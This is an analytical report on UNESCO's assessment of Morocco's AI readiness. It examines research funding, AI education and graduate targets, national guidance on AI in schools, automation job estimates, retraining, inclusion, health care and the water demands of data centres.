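According to UNESCO, Morocco produced 1,123 AI papers in 2022, and its output had grown well compared with that of Tunisia and Libya but was still below that of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

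Researchers had little money. UNESCO put public spending on research and development at about 0.75% of GDP, but the figure may include some private spending, since UNESCO also says that most of the money comes from the public sector. In 2022 only 1.6% of the higher education ministry's budget went to research programmes. UNESCO found one sizeable AI programme, Al Khawarizmi, for projects on practical uses in particular sectors. It received 50 million dirhams in 2019, compared with a budget of 11 billion dirhams for Digital Morocco 2030.

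Teaching was stronger. A website for applicants that UNESCO consulted listed about 36 master's and engineering programmes covering AI or related fields, and Morocco had two new public schools for AI and digital technology, in Berkane and Taroudant. Few courses dealt with AI ethics or the philosophy of technology. UNESCO's one example is the engineering school in Oujda, which has taught applied ethics since 2004 and belongs to the same university as the assessment's lead expert, Belouali.

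Women made up 42.2% of Morocco's engineering graduates in 2018, compared with 26.1% in France and 20.4% in the United States. UNESCO's summary misstates this as 42% of girls graduating in engineering.

Many of these graduates may leave Morocco. UNESCO cites a 2021 study by two consultancies, supported by Huawei, that found a shortage of digital skills in the country. UNESCO suggests that the departure of young engineers and researchers may explain the shortage. It does not say how many leave, and says policymakers need data on the migration of AI specialists.

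In recommendation 9, UNESCO advises Morocco to train more AI specialists, teach more ethics and help teachers keep their knowledge up to date. It thinks the country's good mathematics teaching could make it a regional centre for AI education. One aim is to escape the "click economy", in which people do poorly paid tasks such as labelling images for AI companies. Recommendation 10 is to attract public and private money for research on local problems, including AI's effects on society. UNESCO sets no spending target for either recommendation.

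### Graduates, institutes and schools since the assessment

Two government ministries had already signed an agreement on 15 November 2023 to raise the number of people who complete digital courses each year from 8,000 to 22,000 by 2027, and they hoped to reach 50,000 by 2030. UNESCO gives the 2027 target as 22,000 in its education chapter but 22,500 in its summary. It describes the aim as tripling the number, which would take 24,000.

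Morocco may already have reached its 2027 target of training 22,000 specialists a year. According to iAfrica, a 2026 study by a think tank, the African Center for Strategic Studies and Digitalization, puts the current number at around 22,000. But iAfrica gives no official count to support this, and since the figure matches the target, the think tank may have mistaken a goal for a result. Even a correct count would be a poor measure of how many specialists Moroccan employers gain, because some may go abroad. If 5,000 of the 22,000 left each year, the government would meet its target while employers gained at most 17,000.

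The higher education ministry also announced a national research institute for AI in 2023, and MEA Tech Watch reported the launch of national AI institutes in 2026. The number of researchers these institutes employ or students they train would be better evidence of progress than their announcement or launch. Likewise, UNESCO describes the aims of the AI Movement centre but does not say how many people it has trained or what its research has achieved. The centre was already running when UNESCO made its assessment, so the report cannot have prompted its creation.

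Morocco's Higher Council for Education, Training and Scientific Research (CSEFRS) cites UNESCO's report as evidence that AI is entering education faster than institutions can provide guidance. It does so in its recommendation *Pour l'adoption d'un cadre national d'orientation relatif à l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, which its assembly adopted on 14 April 2026.

CSEFRS cites the report loosely, describing it as an assessment of the education system. UNESCO assessed the whole country and wrote more about courses in AI than about the use of AI in classrooms. The report contributed to the council's case, but the council also drew on an international survey of teachers, data on children's internet use, and accounts from members who represent pupils, students and teachers, and it might well have acted without UNESCO's report.

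According to those members, pupils and teachers already use generative AI to find information, write texts, do schoolwork and prepare lessons. The council fears that a child who receives a finished answer will miss the trial and error through which people learn. It wants primary schools to protect the learning of reading, writing and arithmetic, though it accepts supervised tools that give children immediate feedback. It says secondary pupils should learn how AI works and where it is biased or unreliable, and universities need rules against academic fraud.

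UNESCO largely left this out, since its recommendation 9 is mainly about people who study AI, and most pupils who use AI will never study it. The council also found many separate projects in schools, universities and vocational training but no overall approach. It acted on its own initiative and says it is not offering an action plan, so the government still has to turn the advice into rules.

### What the job estimates measure

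According to UNESCO's chapter on education, 34.8% of Moroccan employment could face a high probability of automation by about 2035. The figure comes from a 2020 paper by T. Abbad and I. Boumahdi for the Ministry of Economy, Finance and Administrative Reform.

UNESCO does not explain how the figure was calculated. The wording resembles that of Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation. Researchers have since applied their method to many countries. Frey and Osborne had machine learning experts judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements and on descriptions of the skills involved, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed jobs in occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk.

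A figure of this kind measures technical exposure, the work that machines could do, which can be very different from the number of jobs lost. For example, a bank clerk in Meknes might spend half the day checking forms. Software may be able to check them, but the bank still has to decide whether the software costs less than the clerk's time and whether it can read local handwriting. If the bank buys the software, it might employ fewer clerks, or keep them all and have them spend more time with customers.

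The result also depends on what researchers count. UNESCO quotes an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 60% of current jobs include activities that machines could take over, and an OECD figure of 14% for jobs under threat in its member countries. A job can include some activities that machines could take over without being under threat itself.

*Robotisation, IA et emploi* (El Mokri, El Abbassi and Ibourk, 2026) also found that Moroccan employment did not shift towards or away from routine work between 2004 and 2018. If technology mainly replaces routine tasks, as one prominent theory holds, the share of workers in routine occupations should have fallen. The possible reasons the paper examines include the early decline of industry and the size of the informal economy.

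This is only mildly reassuring, because the period ended before generative AI became widespread. El Mokri and colleagues note that AI could affect skilled office workers whom earlier machines had not affected, and that automation in richer countries can affect jobs in poorer ones. For example, a French company that automates its customer service might close a call centre in Casablanca even if no Moroccan company has bought the software.

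In a newer estimate reported by iAfrica, the think tank that counted 22,000 digital graduates expects automation to put direct pressure on nearly 1.5 million Moroccan jobs by 2030 and to change the content of another 3.1 million. It subtracts the 180,000 digital jobs it thinks Morocco can create, leaving about 1.32 million jobs at net risk.

The subtraction gives a net loss only if all 1.5 million jobs disappear and the economy creates no other jobs outside the digital sector. Readers of The North Africa Post's *AI Could Displace Over 1.3 Million Moroccan Jobs by 2030* could easily mistake the result for a forecast of unemployment. The government expects more digital jobs, 240,000 by 2030, but the same calculation would still give a net loss of 1.26 million. The assumption that exposed jobs vanish therefore affects the result far more than the disagreement about digital jobs.

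### Retraining and partnerships with firms

In recommendation 11, UNESCO calls for lifelong training, retraining for workers whose skills become outdated, and campaigns to inform the public about AI. It also wants civil servants to learn more about AI, and offers a set of skills it published for them in 2022.

Morocco already had several training schemes when UNESCO assessed it, including the YouCode coding schools, the online platform Academia Raqmya, and new vocational centres called the Cités des Métiers et des Compétences. These centres have room for 34,000 trainees a year and offer training in 12 sectors, one of which is digital technology and AI.

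According to iAfrica, the think tank estimates that Morocco must train or retrain between 250,000 and 480,000 people a year. Even if every trainee at the vocational centres counted towards this need, they would cover less than a seventh of the lower figure. The estimate may be too high, for the same reasons as the job figures, but there would still be a gap if it were much lower.

About 67.6% of the workforce is in the informal economy and usually has no access to formal retraining. A market trader, for example, has no employer to pay for a course. Online lessons could help, but in 2022 only 26.4% of women and 33.8% of men had a computer or tablet, so Academia Raqmya would have to work well on a phone.

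The Maroc IA 2030 roadmap describes AI as a risk to the labour market as well as an opportunity. This is a step towards recommendation 11, though workers will benefit only if the government funds courses and people find jobs after taking them.

Recommendation 12 is to encourage partnerships between the state and private firms. UNESCO cites a count of 126 AI companies in Morocco, compared with 726 in South Africa and 103 in Tunisia. Venture capital investment in Moroccan AI grew between 2020 and 2023 but was still lower than in Tunisia or Egypt. Participants in the consultation asked for simpler procedures, which would probably help small companies most.

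UNESCO's examples of partnerships mainly involve training. The higher education and digital ministries signed an agreement with the software company Oracle on courses and certificates, and the telecoms operator Orange agreed to set up a "Cloud Academy" with the higher education ministry. Such agreements can provide expertise that universities lack, but suppliers have an interest in teaching people to use their own products, which does little for the research on local problems that UNESCO wants. CESE also held a workshop with the employers' federation on how Moroccan businesses could adopt AI.

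### Inclusion and health care

UNESCO found no comprehensive policy on the digital gender gap, and it cites conflicting figures for the size of the gap. The telecoms regulator reported that 88% of women and 91.8% of men used the internet in 2022, a difference UNESCO calls negligible. Those figures imply a female-to-male ratio of about 0.96, but the Digital Gender Gaps index, which UNESCO also cites, gave Morocco about 0.78 in 2023, where 1 means parity. UNESCO does not explain the discrepancy, although a government would need to know which figure is right before deciding how much to spend on the problem.

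Recommendation 13 is to monitor AI for bias and use it to promote equality, for instance through tools that turn sound into sign language. UNESCO asks Morocco to strengthen its existing programmes for women, but does not explicitly ask for the comprehensive policy it had found missing.

In recommendation 14, UNESCO advises Morocco to make health care a priority for AI. It lists several foundations, including a legal framework for telemedicine, a 2019 white paper on digital health and a plan to put a national health identifier on identity cards. These digital health measures were all in place or under way before the report, and none of them requires AI. CSEFRS noticed the same problem in education, where many projects blur the line between digitisation and AI. Confusing the two makes progress on AI easy to overstate.

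The proposed amendments to Law 09-08 could affect how hospitals use patient data. Hospitals would still need to test a diagnostic system on local cases before relying on it, because a model trained mostly on data from European patients may make more mistakes in Morocco.

Trust also matters, but UNESCO's indirect evidence on it is mixed. In one chapter, UNESCO says that many citizens refused to install a Covid-19 tracking app because they were suspicious of it. In another, it counts public use of Covid-19 apps, including Morocco's contact-tracing app Wiqaytna, as a sign that the country is ready for digital health.

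Recommendation 15 is to promote uses of AI with a high social impact, such as predicting epidemics or helping disabled people get around. CSEFRS reports that the education ministry has similar projects, which use data analysis and some AI to monitor pupils dropping out of school. CSEFRS gives no results for them. The useful measure would be how many pupils stay in school after a teacher acts on a warning.

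### Culture, the environment, farming and energy

Morocco had no policy on using AI to preserve its cultural heritage, and UNESCO found that cultural policy gave AI no particular role. The country had made its heritage easier to see by putting 7,000 items on an online portal in 2019 and later opening a website, culture.ma. UNESCO's recommendation 16, which also touches on copyright, proposes a working group or a mandate for the ministries concerned.

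UNESCO found a similar gap in environmental policy. Morocco came ninth in an international climate performance index and had a low-carbon strategy for 2050, but neither this strategy nor its other environmental policies dealt with the effects of AI. UNESCO again recommends working groups and mandates for ministries.

UNESCO's advice on data centres is harder to follow. In recommendation 6 it tells Morocco to increase their capacity, but in recommendation 16 it warns that they need a lot of electricity, and water for cooling. It cites Microsoft, which used about 6.4 billion litres of water in 2022, two billion more than the year before. That figure covers the whole company, so it is little help in estimating what one centre in Casablanca would use.

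The conflict is serious because Morocco is a dry country where farming already takes much of the water. In recommendation 17, UNESCO suggests using AI to manage water on farms and to improve clean energy policy. An irrigation system that waters a field only when the soil needs it could save more water than its share of a data centre's consumption. But UNESCO does not compare the two amounts, and the comparison would depend on location, because water saved on a farm in one river basin does not help a town in another, where a data centre may be drawing on the same supply as households.

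Operators can reduce the problem, but the solutions usually have drawbacks. Air cooling saves water but tends to use more electricity. Solar or wind power cuts emissions but not the water that evaporates in a cooling tower. Most of the data centres UNESCO lists are on the coast and might be able to use seawater, but the one at Benguérir is inland. Morocco could require operators to publish their expected water and electricity use before it approves a site, such as the AI data centre planned for Eureka Park. UNESCO asks for systems that are economical with data, resources and energy, but it does not propose a disclosure rule or a limit on water use.
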